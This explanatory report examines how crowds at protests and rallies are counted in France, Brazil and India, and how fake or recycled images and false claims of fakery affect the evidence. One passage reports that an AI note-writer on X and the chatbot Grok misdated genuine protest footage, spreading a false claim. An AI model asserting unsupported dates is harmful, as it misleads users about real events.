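The sensor comes from Eurecam, a French company that sells the same equipment to airports and museums. Occurrence places it in a window above the route, often in a hotel room, so that it covers the whole boulevard and both pavements. The sensor detects people's outlines and counts everyone who passes, including bystanders, journalists and plain-clothes police officers, but it counts a parent with a child on their shoulders as one person.

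An operator has to watch the sensor and correct its count, because a smoke flare, a balloon or a sudden surge in the crowd can make it miscount. Rolland writes in a 2021 article for the mathematics magazine *Tangente* that Occurrence also uses manual counts to correct the raw figures.

Adary gives the margin of error as 3 per cent either way. To test the sensor, Occurrence filmed an entire march and recounted it frame by frame with journalists, which takes about eight hours for a two-and-a-half-hour march. It also tried the sensor at marathons and half-marathons, where the number of runners is known from their bibs. This is a clever way to get a reliable count of a moving crowd to compare against, and it showed that the sensor miscounted people who moved too fast. But runners aren't packed shoulder to shoulder like marchers, so races are a weaker test of how well the sensor counts a dense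 march.

The error could also vary with the kind of march. Adary says union marches in Paris are long, with gaps between the contingents, while climate marches are short and dense, and the "yellow vest" protesters of 2018 and 2019 walked fast and were strung out. If the sensor misses more people in a dense crowd, it will undercount climate marches more than union marches, and comparisons between them will be inaccurate even when the same firm does both counts.

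A bigger problem is that the 3 per cent covers only the people who pass the sensor. Occurrence at first used two counting points on some marches but increasingly used one. Adary admits this was partly to avoid a dilemma if the two gave different figures. That is a poor reason, because a difference can reveal a mistake or show that people joined and left between the points. In Hong Kong, the volunteers' count at A alone would have been 23 per cent below the total they reached with both checkpoints and the survey, and at B alone 28 per cent below. Marches in Paris may lose fewer people along the way, but a single sensor can't measure how many.

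### Occurrence against the police and the unions

Occurrence usually comes out close to the police. Over 30 protests, according to The Local, which cites *Le Monde*, its figures were generally 15 per cent higher than the police's and "250 percent lower" than the organisers'. (No figure can be 250 per cent lower than another. Presumably the organisers claimed about two and a half or three and a half times as many people.)

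The French police also count people passing fixed points on the route. They count marchers in lines of ten, compare several estimates, take the average and add 10 per cent. Close agreement between the police and sensor counts is decent evidence that both count passers-by competently, but much weaker evidence about total attendance. Someone who marches only the first half-mile may pass neither the police nor the sensor.

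ANSA's *Parigi guerra di cifre sul corteo fra 500 000 e 55 000* (2023) reports three figures for the Paris march against a rise in the pension age on 31 January 2023: 500,000 people according to the CGT, one of France's largest unions, 87,000 according to the police and 55,000 according to Occurrence. The CGT had announced its figure early in the afternoon, so it can hardly have been a count of the finished march. But Occurrence's figure was also 37 per cent below the police's, far outside a 3 per cent margin.

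The route may explain why Occurrence's count differed from the police figure. ZNetwork's *France the showdown to make Macron give in* reports that the march had to split because the crowd would otherwise have been stuck at its starting point, the Place d'Italie. It is unclear whether Occurrence covered both branches, but 32,000 people on a street without a sensor would account for the whole difference. In Hong Kong, the team had a spare device ready for this problem and still had to work out how many of the people it counted later rejoined the main march.

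Some of the firm's critics doubt its independence. The Local reports accusations of links to President Emmanuel Macron's party, and Initiative communiste's *Comptage des manifestants par « occurence »* objects that the firm's clients include government ministries and the state railway, SNCF. Adary agrees that a crowd figure is only as credible as its source is independent, but replies that the news organisations examined the firm and its method before using its numbers. The client list is a reason to check the counts but not evidence that they are wrong. The frame-by-frame recount with journalists answers the critics better than any statement about independence, and it would be stronger if the unions had taken part.

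Other critics say Occurrence understates its margin of error. The firm told The Local it was still working on this. For the reasons above, the critics are probably right if the figure is meant to include everyone who marched, but may be wrong if it includes only the people who passed the window.

Adary answers the organisers more bluntly, saying that the true number is roughly a tenth of what they claim and that they should accept that 35,000 or 40,000 people on the streets of Paris is already a significant march. A tenfold exaggeration is close to what happened in January 2023, when the CGT claimed nine times Occurrence's figure, but it greatly overstates the average gap across the 30 protests.

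Occurrence was still in business in 2025, when its newsletter advertised AI courses for communications staff and named Adary as managing director (Occurrence, 2025), but it is unclear whether the firm still counts marches. After the national strike of 5 November 2026, Actu Alt Plus' *Combien de manifestants le 5 novembre ?* (2026) described Occurrence's counts in the present tense but gave only the two traditional figures for the day. The interior ministry counted 65,000 people in Paris, and the CGT claimed 350,000. The union's total was 5.4 times the ministry's in Paris and 2.4 times the ministry's outside it.

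## Do machine counts settle political disputes?

Machine counts have shown that some crowd figures in Brazil were greatly inflated, but they haven't ended the disputes. A Brazilian research group has counted rallies of both the left and the right since 2022, and it publishes its method. Politicians still claim whatever crowd figures they like, and in October 2026 the researchers said that a presidential campaign had not authorised them to fly their drone.

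The group is the Monitor do Debate Político no Meio Digital, which Pablo Ortellado and Márcio Moretto coordinate at the University of São Paulo (USP). It grew out of research on political polarisation, according to Agência Brasil's *Survey* (2024), and it also interviews people in the crowd about their views. By 2025 it was working with Cebrap, a Brazilian research centre, and the non-profit More in Common.

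### São Paulo, February 2024

On 25 February 2024, former president Jair Bolsonaro gathered his supporters on São Paulo's Avenida Paulista while police were investigating him over an alleged coup plot. The state security department put the crowd at 600,000 on the avenue and 750,000 with the side streets (Jornal da Chapada, 2024). The Monitor estimated 185,000 at the 3 p.m. peak.

The Monitor ran P2PNet on eleven drone photographs and put the marked pictures in its report so readers could inspect them. But those pictures were taken at 5 p.m., according to Jornal do Campus (2024), USP's student newspaper. At that time the team counted 45,030 people, plus or minus 5,400.

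The Monitor's 3 p.m. figure of 185,000 is much less well documented than its 5 p.m. figure of 45,030. It calls the later figure a count and the earlier one an estimate, but gives no margin of error for the estimate and does not explain how it was reached. The team also had photographs from 3 p.m., so it may have run P2PNet on those, or it may have scaled up the later count by comparing how full the avenue looked. Readers can check only the 45,030, which hardly anyone disputed, although the 185,000 became the famous number.

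The size of the avenue still makes the Monitor's figure more plausible than that of the police. Jornal do Campus, citing the polling institute Datafolha, gives the area as 136,000 square metres, including pavements, bus stops, flower beds and cycle lanes. The Monitor's count of 185,000 works out at an average of 1.4 people per square metre. The police figure of 600,000 would require an average of 4.4 along the whole avenue, which is more than the usual figure for a very dense crowd. Parts of the avenue were certainly packed, and a student who went to watch had to use the parallel streets to get around. But rallies thin out towards the edges, which the police figure doesn't allow for.

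Emerson Massera, a police spokesman, told the newspaper that the force had divided the site into areas, estimated the density of each from aerial images and reports from officers on the ground, and multiplied density by area. This is the Jacobs method, which works if the densities are right. The Brazilian Report's *Bolsonaro still commands followers, but what good will that do him?* notes that critics objected to the lack of transparency and the politics of the state government. Governor Tarcísio de Freitas had been one of the rally's main speakers.

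The department's earlier estimate adds to the suspicion. According to ABCD Jornal, the department used aerial images and maps to estimate that 125,000 people attended a Bolsonaro rally on the same avenue on 7 September 2021, when João Doria, by then an opponent of Bolsonaro, was governor. Its figure for the 2024 rally, held under a governor friendly to Bolsonaro, was almost five times as high. The crowd may have grown, since the Monitor's researchers considered the 2024 rally the largest since 2015. They didn't count the 2021 rally, however, so it is unclear how much of the increase was real.

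### Why 12 per cent is not a margin of error

The Monitor reports that P2PNet has a precision of 72.9 per cent, an "accuracy" of 69.5 per cent in identifying individuals, and a mean error of 12 per cent on aerial images with more than 500 people. P2PNet's developers published the same first two figures as the model's precision and recall on NWPU-Crowd, a collection of internet photographs, so those figures probably describe its performance on that collection rather than at rallies in São Paulo.

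Recall is the share of real people that the software finds. With these scores, it would find 695 people in a crowd of 1,000 and mark another 258 points where there was nobody, for a total of 953. The total is only 5 per cent too low, although more than a quarter of the points are wrong.

The mean error of 12 per cent matters more to anyone using the totals. News organisations often call it a margin of error, as Congresso em Foco (2025) did, and the Monitor encourages this by putting "±" before it. Readers of opinion polls will assume that such a margin describes a 95 per cent confidence interval. If pollsters repeated a survey many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value.

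The Monitor's interviews at the February rally do have a margin of this kind. The team questioned 575 people, and the standard formula for a sample of that size gives:

1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 575) = 0.041, or about 4 percentage points

By contrast, readers can't tell from a mean error of 12 per cent how often the true number lies within 12 per cent of the count. If the software is off by 5 per cent on nine images and by 75 per cent on a tenth, its mean error is 12 per cent, even though nine of the ten errors are smaller than that.

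Suppose instead that the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. A mean error of 12 per cent then implies a standard deviation of about 15 per cent. Only about 58 in 100 counts would be within 12 per cent of the truth, and including 95 in 100 would require a range of nearly 30 per cent either way. For the 5 p.m. count, that range is roughly 32,000 to 58,000 people, compared with the published 39,600 to 50,400.

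Adding up the counts from eleven photographs would narrow this range only if their errors were independent. The calculation also assumes that the software does as well on a new rally as it did on the test images. Calculating a true confidence interval for a rally would require repeated tests on whole rallies of known size.

### Copacabana, March 2025

On 16 March 2025, Bolsonaro held a rally on Rio de Janeiro's Copacabana beachfront to demand an amnesty for people convicted over the 8 January 2023 attacks on government buildings. The Monitor counted 18,300 people, plus or minus 2,200, and Datafolha estimated 30,000, according to Correio Braziliense's *Pressão pelo PL da anistia* (2025). Rio's military police, the state force that patrols the streets, said on X that more than 400,000 had come. The force answers to Governor Cláudio Castro, a Bolsonaro ally who attended the rally, according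 to Brazil Reports' *Bolsonaro leads rally in Rio as criminal charges loom* (2025).

The site could not have held 400,000. Congresso em Foco reported that the rally closed two blocks of the Avenida Atlântica, between Rua Barão de Ipanema and Rua Xavier da Silveira. If that stretch was 300 metres long, a generous estimate, and 80 metres wide from the buildings to the sand, it covered 24,000 square metres, enough for 96,000 people at four per square metre. If the crowd also filled 100 metres of beach down to the water, the space would hold 216,000 at the same density. A crowd of 400,000 would have had to stand more than seven to a square metre, on sand, in March heat. People could have spilled along the avenue in both directions, but then the police would have had to close more of it.

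Turnover doesn't make the figure plausible either. If 18,300 people were present at any given time during a four-hour rally, a total attendance of 400,000 would mean that the average person stayed for 11 minutes.

The police seem to have had no method behind their figure. The news site G1 reported that they had estimated the crowd by eye, according to a headline in a list of press coverage of the Monitor filed under *Ato pró-Bolsonaro reúne 37,6 mil apoiadores na Paulista*. Goulart (2025), a political scientist at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, wrote that the force had not published such estimates for years and accused it of taking sides. A headline in a similar list, filed under *Parada LGBTQIA+*, reports that a congresswoman or state deputy took the matter to public prosecutors.

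The gap between the Monitor and Datafolha is harder to explain. The Monitor used photographs from noon, so Datafolha may have measured the crowd at another time, or it may have tried to include people who came and went. But Datafolha was not alone in finding more people than the Monitor. The news site Poder360 counted more at a rally that June, and headlines give higher figures for two other rallies in 2025:

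| Rally | Monitor | Other count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copacabana, 16 March | 18,300 | 30,000 (Datafolha) | 64% |
| Avenida Paulista, 6 April | 44,900 | 59,900 | 33% |
| Avenida Paulista, June | 12,400 | 16,400 (Poder360) | 32% |
| Avenida Paulista, without Bolsonaro | 37,600 | 57,600 | 53% |

If the differences were random, some of the other counts would probably be lower than the Monitor's. The Monitor's software may consistently miss people, the other counters may assume too high a density, or they may be measuring something slightly different. Two careful counts of a Brazilian rally can differ by a third or more, so the margin of plus or minus 12 per cent is too narrow as a guide to how many people were there. The gap between the Monitor's count and the police figure was much larger, since the police figure was almost 22 times the Monitor's.

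### Accusations of bias

After the February 2024 count, Bolsonaro's supporters attacked the Monitor and USP on social media and accused the researchers of partisanship. Ortellado told Jornal do Campus that Brazilians were used to inflated numbers, often guesses, so a realistic count looked small even for a gigantic rally. He agreed that the software could miss people or mistake objects for heads, but said these errors could not make it count 750,000 people as 180,000.

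He also conceded part of the critics' case, saying that conservatives make up half of Brazil but a tiny minority in its universities, especially in the humanities, and that this was one reason for the distrust. Camila Rocha, a political scientist at Cebrap, argued that the attacks served to ridicule academics online and, in the longer run, to strip universities of public money.

The Copacabana argument was also about who was counting. X lets users attach notes to posts they consider misleading, and the Birdwatch Archive (2025) preserves many of them. In an anonymous note from the evening of the rally, one user cited the police's experience with crowds and accused USP of a political bias that "tends to falsify data". In an opposing note, also in the archive, another user replied that the police had previously said they didn't estimate crowds at all, and that they had made a strange exception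 for the governor's ally. Neither user mentioned how many people the avenue could hold, which readers could have checked using a map.

The Monitor's counts of left-wing rallies are the best evidence against the charge of bias, because they disappointed the left too. It counted only about 1,600 people at a May Day rally with President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, Bolsonaro's left-wing successor, and 6,600 at an anti-amnesty march in São Paulo that several left-wing members of Congress attended, according to Congresso em Foco. Congresso em Foco also reported that the Monitor counted 4,000 people at a pro-amnesty rally in Brasília in May 2025, while the president of Bolsonaro's Liberal Party claimed 10,000.

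Bias could still enter through people's choices about when to fly the drone, which photographs to use to cover the site and whether to include the side streets. In February 2024, counts from photographs taken at 3 p.m. and 5 p.m. differed by 140,000 people. Publishing every photograph with its time would answer this objection better than general assurances about the software.

### Did the police stop counting?

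São Paulo's authorities apparently gave no crowd estimate for at least one rally, according to the G1 headline about the Rio police estimating by eye. It was probably Bolsonaro's amnesty rally on the Avenida Paulista on 6 April 2025, for which Congresso em Foco reported the Monitor's count of 44,900.

It is unclear whether this became a standing policy or whether the Monitor had anything to do with it. The department may have wanted to avoid another embarrassing comparison. Massera had already described its estimates as a by-product of planning how to police a rally, shared with the press as a courtesy, so the department could easily stop sharing them. In Rio, by contrast, a police force that had said it didn't estimate crowds later published a huge figure.

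### The 2026 election

Bolsonaro's son Flávio, a senator, ran against Lula for president in 2026. On 7 September, Brazil's independence day, the Monitor counted 28,500 people at the peak of his rally on the Avenida Paulista (Correio da Manhã, 2026). InfoMoney's *Monitor da USP estima 28,5 mil pessoas em ato de Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) focused on the 32.5 per cent fall from the previous year's 42,200. On 18 October, a week before the runoff, the count peaked at 71,900 at 12.20 p.m., according to Veja's *O tamanho do público no ato de Flávio Bolsonaro na Paulista* (2026).

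Such comparisons are probably the best use of the Monitor's numbers because, as with the inauguration photographs, a consistent miscount doesn't change the ratio between two crowds. The table gives the Monitor's peak figures for rallies of Bolsonaro's movement on the avenue. The September 2024 figure comes from a third list of headlines, *Manifestantes em Copacabana preferem Tarcísio se Bolsonaro seguir inelegível*.

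| Date | Peak attendance |
|---|---|
| 7 September 2022 | 32,700 |
| 25 February 2024 | 185,000 |
| 7 September 2024 | 45,400 |
| 6 April 2025 | 44,900 |
| June 2025 | 12,400 |
| 7 September 2025 | 42,200 |
| 7 September 2026 | 28,500 |
| 18 October 2026 | 71,900 |

The growth between the two rallies of 2026 is too large for counting errors to explain. If the September figure were 30 per cent too low and the October figure 30 per cent too high, the true numbers would be about 41,000 and 55,000, still an increase of a third. The evidence for a collapse after February 2024 is weaker, because the starting figure of 185,000 is the only one whose origin the Monitor did not explain. Foreign news organisations still relied on it. Firstpost used the fall from 185,000 to 45,000 to 12,400 to show that Bolsonaro's support on the streets was dwindling. If the team did scale up the 185,000 from a later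 count, the change of method could account for part of that fall.

Lula held his own rally on the avenue on Sunday 11 October, but the Monitor has no figure for it to compare with the one for Flávio Bolsonaro's. The counting groups said the next day that Lula's campaign had not authorised the drone flight, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Campanha de Lula não autorizou sobrevoo de drone para contagem de público* (2026).

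The campaign's reason is unclear. Drones near a sitting president are an obvious security concern, but the campaign may also have feared a low count, since Lula's opponents had used the tiny May Day crowd against him. Either way, voters could not compare the two candidates' crowds on the same avenue, a week apart, by the same method. According to Gazeta de Novo's *Campanha de Lula aciona TSE após post falso sobre comício na Paulista* (2026), the campaign also asked Brazil's electoral court to remove posts that passed off old images as scenes from the rally. Panho's *Campanha de Lula aciona o TSE e aponta fake news* (2026) reports that the campaign identified one scene as a protest in Chile.

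An independent count that needs a drone therefore depends on the cooperation of the people it might embarrass. This could bias the whole record even if every count in it is accurate. If campaigns allowed flights only when they expected a full avenue, the published counts would make rallies look better attended than they usually are, and improving the software would not correct the bias.

### A total that outsiders could not check

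The government of Uttar Pradesh, the Indian state that organised the 2025 Kumbh Mela, announced that more than 660 million people had bathed at the 45-day Hindu festival in Prayagraj. Officials said the figure came from cameras with AI software that estimated the crowd. Before the festival, they had also spoken of using radio-tagged wristbands and a phone app to avoid counting the same pilgrim twice. But the government lacked the Monitor's openness and did not publish the images, the count from each camera or the corrections for repeat visits, which anyone else would need to recalculate the total.

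660 million different people would be about 45 per cent of India's population. The figure is more plausible as a sum of daily attendance, which counts a pilgrim who bathed on three days three times. Even then, the total depends on whether the software counts someone again when they pass another camera on the same day. If the average pilgrim passed two cameras a day and the software counted them at both, the total would be twice the true number.

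Measuring the site can't settle the matter the way it did at Copacabana. The government reported about 76 million bathers on the busiest day, 29 January, and the festival ground covered about 40 square kilometres. If the average pilgrim stayed for six hours, about 19 million people would have been there at once, or one for every two square metres, which is crowded but physically possible.

Transport gives another reason for doubt. If only one in ten of the 76 million came by train, the railways would have had to bring 7.6 million people to a single city, while the whole Indian network carries roughly 20 million passengers a day. This doesn't refute the figure, because pilgrims could have arrived over several days and most came by road. An outsider can show that the figure is surprising but cannot find the mistake in it, if there is one. With the Monitor's 5 p.m. photographs, a sceptic could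 check the marked points and find the trees and handbags that were counted as people.

### Do people accept the count?

The most direct evidence comes from a survey about the two photographs of the National Mall that started the argument over the size of the crowd at Donald Trump's first inauguration. In the days after Trump took office, Schaffner and Luks (2018), in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, showed nearly 1,400 American adults the 2017 photograph beside one from Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration. They asked half of them which picture came from which inauguration. Forty-one per cent of Trump's voters got it wrong, compared with 8 per cent of Hillary Clinton's. Many of the wrong answers could have been honest mistakes, because someone who believed that Trump drew the larger crowd would match him with the fuller picture.

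The researchers asked the other half only which picture showed more people. Answering required no knowledge of politics, and the difference was obvious. Even so, 15 per cent of Trump voters chose the emptier picture, compared with 2 per cent of Clinton voters and 3 per cent of people who hadn't voted.

Schaffner and Luks conclude that some of these people knew the right answer but gave the wrong one to show support for Trump, which they call expressive responding. If they are right, better evidence won't change what such people say, because they aren't mistaken about the picture. The result is still fairly encouraging, since 85 per cent of Trump's voters answered correctly. However, the pictures had no labels, and voters who didn't recognise them had no partisan reason to answer wrongly, so the experiment may understate how many would do so if the pictures were labelled.

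Other experiments support both points. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock and colleagues paid people small sums for correct answers to factual questions, and the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers shrank sharply. Some of the gap had therefore come from people giving answers that favored their party rather than answers they believed. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), Nyhan and colleagues found that correcting Trump's false claims made his supporters' beliefs more accurate but didn't make them like him less.

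None of these experiments used a machine count, which requires more trust than a pair of photographs. Anyone can see that one lawn is emptier than another, but to accept a count of 18,300 rather than 30,000, a reader has to trust the software, the choice of photographs and the time of the flight. People who already distrust universities can object to any of these, and some of the objections are reasonable.

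In Brazil, both camps seem to accept the Monitor's counts when they show low turnout for the other side. Moretto's lists include headlines about government supporters mocking the turnout at an amnesty rally, and about Bolsonaro's supporters calling the left's march against the amnesty a flop. This acceptance is partisan, but it means both sides repeat numbers from the same source.

The clearest change is in news coverage. In 2018, a Brazilian reporter who wanted a crowd figure from someone other than the police or the organisers might have waited days for one or never got it. On 18 October 2026, Veja published the Monitor's figure less than three hours after the peak. Foreign coverage also changed. After the February 2024 rally, the Taipei Times (2024) gave USP's estimate first and the police's larger one second. DW reported about 18,000 people at Copacabana, where organisers had hoped for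 a million. The police's figure of 400,000 led to coverage of the police themselves.

Goulart doubts that the count matters much to the rallies' organisers. She argues that the rallies' main purpose is now to produce material for social media, and that suitably cropped clips from Copacabana show a beachfront full of people in yellow and green. Supporters who see only those clips have no reason to look up the count.

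## How do fake images, and false claims of fakery, affect the evidence?

Counting software counts the heads in whatever picture someone gives it. If the picture shows last year's rally, the software may count that rally accurately and still give the wrong number for this year's. If somebody copies a block of 5,000 people and pastes it over an empty lawn, the total goes up by about 5,000. P2PNet would also mark the heads in a generated crowd, and the marked picture could look as convincing as one from a real demonstration.

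The teams in São Paulo and Hong Kong used their own cameras, so they knew where their pictures came from. Someone who counts a crowd in a picture from social media usually doesn't. People can also call a genuine picture fake and so discredit any count based on it.

### Real crowds that people called fake

Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for US president, held a rally at an airport near Detroit on 7 August 2024. Four days later her opponent, Donald Trump, claimed that a photograph of the crowd was AI-generated. "There was nobody there!" he wrote, as CNN (2024) reported.

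The theory had spread on X the day before. PetaPixel's *Trump Wrongly Claims Photos of Harris Rally Crowds Are AI-Generated* (2024) traces it to the commentator Dinesh D'Souza, though a timeline by the fact-checker PolitiFact includes an earlier post by the mixed martial arts fighter Jake Shields. D'Souza told people to look at the side of Harris's plane, which reflected no crowd. Other photographs show the plane was angled away from the crowd, so no reflection would have been visible.

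Journalists who had travelled with Harris and others waiting on the tarmac saw the crowd themselves, according to Los Angeles Times' *Trump, railing about crowd sizes, falsely claims a photo from a Harris* (2024). Reuters and Getty photographers took similar pictures, and numerous videos show a similar crowd. Planting matching fakes with several competing news agencies would have been much harder than making one convincing fake. An image expert consulted by PolitiFact also found no sign of manipulation, but this is weaker evidence because a good fake could pass the same examination.

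None of this established how many people were at the rally. The Harris campaign said 15,000. CBS News' *Trump falsely claims Harris campaign used AI to fake crowd in Detroit* attributes the same number to local reporters, while WDIV's *Trump falsely claims Harris campaign ‘faked’ Detroit rally photos* (2024) acknowledges that the station was at the rally but did not count the crowd.

A similar dispute followed the No Kings protests of 18 October 2025. The television channel MSNBC showed aerial footage of a large crowd on Boston Common, and posts on X claimed it dated from 2017. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim. Jacobson and Tuquero (2025), in *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017*, used a monitoring service to confirm that MSNBC had broadcast the footage at about 11.35 a.m. on the day of the protest. The broadcast time doesn't show when the footage was filmed, since a channel can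 broadcast an old clip.

Pictures from other stations are better evidence. Four stations in Boston and one in New Hampshire showed similar aerial views that day. Thompson (2025), in *MSNBC Did NOT Broadcast Old Footage From 2017*, found that one of them, NBC10, had broadcast its aerial view live at 11.15. Thompson also compared MSNBC's footage with aerial video of the 2017 protest and used landmarks to show that the earlier crowd had gathered in a different part of the Common. MSNBC told her that its footage was genuine, but the other evidence was strong enough without the channel's confirmation.

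AI helped to spread the false date. According to PolitiFact (2025), which cites the BBC, an AI system wrote a proposed note for X that dated the footage to 2017, with links that didn't prove it. X's users had not approved the note, but Grok, the platform's chatbot, repeated the claim in some replies.

Grok had also misdated footage of a right-wing rally a month earlier. Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally* (2025) reports that the chatbot attributed police video of Tommy Robinson's London march to a 2020 protest in Trafalgar Square. A statue of the eighth Duke of Devonshire in the video shows that it was filmed about five minutes' walk from the square. The statue couldn't establish the year, so Full Fact also relied on the police, who had released the video, and on other people's footage of the same spot. Grok gave the correct date in many other replies, so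 users asking about the same video could get different answers.

### Generated and recycled crowds

On 1 November 2026 India's main opposition alliance, the INDIA bloc, held a rally at Ramlila Maidan, a large open ground in Delhi. A picture supposedly taken there at 9.30 that morning showed a huge crowd. Anika K (2026), in *AI-Generated Images Falsely Linked to INDIA's ‘Chalo Dilli’ Rally*, found that the faces on the picture's banners did not resemble the party leaders they were meant to show, and that the stage did not match the one in a Reuters photograph. The picture also contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that some AI companies add to images made or edited with their tools.

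Jagdish Thakor, a former member of parliament from Congress, the party that led the rally, had shared the picture (Hindustan Times, *BJP slams Congress over 'AI image' of INDIA bloc's Ramlila Maidan rally*, 2026). The governing BJP used it to argue that the real crowd had been small. *Rijiju says Congress used AI image to inflate Ramlila crowd* (Mithun MK, 2026) reports that a government minister mocked Congress for not even faking a full ground properly. Another BJP politician said that 5,000 to 7,000 of the 28,000 chairs were empty at one point in the afternoon and that 40 per cent of the ground was vacant.

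Those figures still put 21,000 to 23,000 people in the chairs, not counting anyone standing. That is far below the million the alliance had projected. A million people at four per square metre would need 25 hectares, several times the area of the ground. Congress replied with its own drone footage and claimed that hundreds of thousands had come. The original drone files would have been a much better basis for a count than the generated picture, which gave opponents a reason to dismiss the rest of the evidence.

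A real video was also shared as footage of the wrong rally. Anika K found in *Old Video Shared as Turnout in Ramlila Maidan Rally* (2026) that it showed a rally on 14 December 2025, not the later one. Landmarks could not be used to spot the mistake because both rallies took place at Ramlila Maidan. A reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, led to a similar video from December, and Congress's Facebook account had posted the same scenes on the day of the earlier rally.

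Supporters can recycle pictures to inflate a rally, and opponents can do it to discredit one. Lula's campaign alleged the latter in its October 2026 complaint to Brazil's electoral court about the protest scene from Chile. Bezerra (2026), in *Campanha de Lula aciona TSE contra publicações falsas sobre ato na Paulista*, reports that the complaint also covered vandalism accusations and old images of people using drugs, which the posts linked to Lula's supporters. The posts had at least a million views on Instagram alone.

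The complaint was therefore about the crowd's behaviour, not its size. It was also one side's account, and the court had yet to consider it when Bezerra wrote. According to Panho, the campaign accused its opponents of generalising from isolated incidents, which suggests that some of the behaviour may have been real. Without the Monitor's drone, there were no independent, timed photographs of the whole avenue to compare with the disputed scenes.

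The British fact-checker Full Fact has found several AI-generated videos of protests. It published *AI-generated video of people marching in London shared online* (2026) and *AI-generated video of Manchester protest shared on social media* (2026) two days apart in September. In November, people shared a generated video of marchers with Union Jacks and St George's flags thousands of times, according to *AI-generated protest video shared thousands of times online* (2026).

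It is often unclear whether the people who make these videos want to mislead anyone about turnout or only want viewers. PolitiFact (2025) reported that one TikTok account posted a generated video of a No Kings crowd in Britain and an almost identical one of a crowd in Washington. Whoever runs the account may not care much about either protest, but the videos can still mislead someone trying to estimate turnout.

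### The liar's dividend

A politician may gain support by calling true evidence fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this gain the liar's dividend. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested it in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In three of the five experiments, everyone read about the scandal, and in the other two, some people watched a video instead. In four of the five, the politician then either stayed silent or dismissed the story as misinformation. In one version of the denial, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents. The researchers had written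 these denials themselves and told participants so afterwards. They asked whether participants would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

When the report was written, both denials raised support for the politician compared with silence, the first by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and political psychologists regard 0.2 as a medium effect. In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of people who read a report followed by silence opposed the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read a denial. The denials made even supporters of the other party less hostile to the politician.

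Denials of video evidence had no clear effect in 2021, whether they blamed opponents or cast general doubt. When the experiment was repeated in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but casting general doubt still had no clear effect. The change might be because more people had heard of deepfakes by then, because the midterm elections had just taken place, or because the two groups of participants differed.

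The effect on belief in the scandal is less certain. Most of the experiments found no clear change, but in the last one, which used a clearer question, belief fell from 44 per cent to about 35 per cent. Claims of misinformation did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence. They gained politicians more support than an apology did, by 0.10 standard deviations, but not clearly more than an ordinary denial that did not mention misinformation. The dividend may therefore depend less on fear of AI than its name suggests.

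These experiments are only indirect evidence about crowds. They tested scandals, not photographs of rallies, and the politicians were defending themselves, whereas Trump and Cruz were attacking their opponents' turnout. The video results also date from before convincing generators were widely available, so they may be too reassuring for 2026. But a crowd count usually reaches the public in a written report, and politicians in the experiments could dismiss written reports most easily. Publishing the photographs or video with the count may make it harder to dismiss.

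### How to verify a crowd picture

The best place to start checking a photo is the photographer's original file. It usually records the time and the camera, and sometimes the location. Social media platforms often remove this information and compress the picture, so their copies have less detail. But anyone can edit the recorded time, and a camera's clock may be wrong. A long sequence of original files is harder to fake than a single one, since people, flags and shadows all have to move consistently between frames.

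Pictures taken by different people from different angles can confirm that a crowd existed, as they did in Detroit. If two photographs show the same banner beside the same gap in the crowd, they probably show the same moment. Pictures from other angles may also show an empty area just outside a tightly framed shot. But ten copies of one picture are one piece of evidence, even if ten accounts post it as their own.

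Landmarks show where somebody took a picture, but they can narrow down the date only if something has changed, such as a shopfront, scaffolding or the design of a stage. In Boston, landmarks ruled out the 2017 protest that people had named, but they could not rule out every earlier gathering in the same part of the Common.

On a sunny day, shadows can help with the time and the date. On level ground:

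shadow length = object's height ÷ tan(sun's elevation)

At 11.35 a.m. in Boston, the sun is about 36 degrees above the horizon on 18 October and 56 degrees on 19 August, the date of the 2017 protest. A ten-metre lamp post therefore casts a shadow nearly 14 metres long in October and less than 7 metres in August. An August shadow can be as long earlier or later in the day, but it points in a different direction. Shadows can't identify the year, because the sun follows almost the same path every 18 October. They are also useless under thick cloud.

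A signed provenance record can show whether a file has changed. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera that follows the standard computes a short code, called a hash, from the image and signs it with a secret key, usually along with the time and details of the device. If someone later alters the image, its hash no longer matches the signed one. Editing software that follows the standard can add a signed entry describing the change.

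A valid signature proves that the image has not changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. It doesn't prove that the caption is true or that the scene was real, since someone could photograph a generated crowd on a screen. A missing signature proves very little, because many cameras don't add one and many websites remove it. Photographers at a protest may also have good reason not to publish details that could identify them.

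### Watermarks and automatic detectors

Watermarks such as SynthID mark images that came from an AI tool. The watermark helped to expose the Delhi picture and a generated image of a protest in Paris, described in Full Fact's *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower* (2026). But the Delhi result showed only that someone had generated or edited the image with OpenAI's tools. A genuine photograph that a supporter had brightened with the same tools might give the same result, so the mismatched stage was important additional evidence. An image without a watermark may still have come from an AI tool that doesn't add one.

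Automatic detectors look for statistical traces of generation in the image itself. In *AI-Generated Image Shared To Show INDIA Bloc’s Rally at Ramlila Maidan* (2026), Anika K used a detector called Hive on three generated images connected with the Delhi rally, all of which also had the watermark. Hive gave one picture of the crowd a 69 per cent likelihood of being AI-generated, another supposed view of the crowd 99.9 per cent, and a fake newspaper page 96.2 per cent. Someone who acted only on scores above 90 per cent would have missed the first picture, the one a politician had shared.

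Three images are far too few to measure a detector's accuracy, and they don't show how often it flags genuine photographs as fake, a rate that is unclear for dense crowds as of 2026. Domain shift affects detectors as it does counting models, so a new image generator, heavy compression or a screenshot can make them less accurate. Fact-checkers look for obvious glitches such as distorted faces, but these will probably become rarer, and compression can make tiny faces in a real crowd look distorted too.

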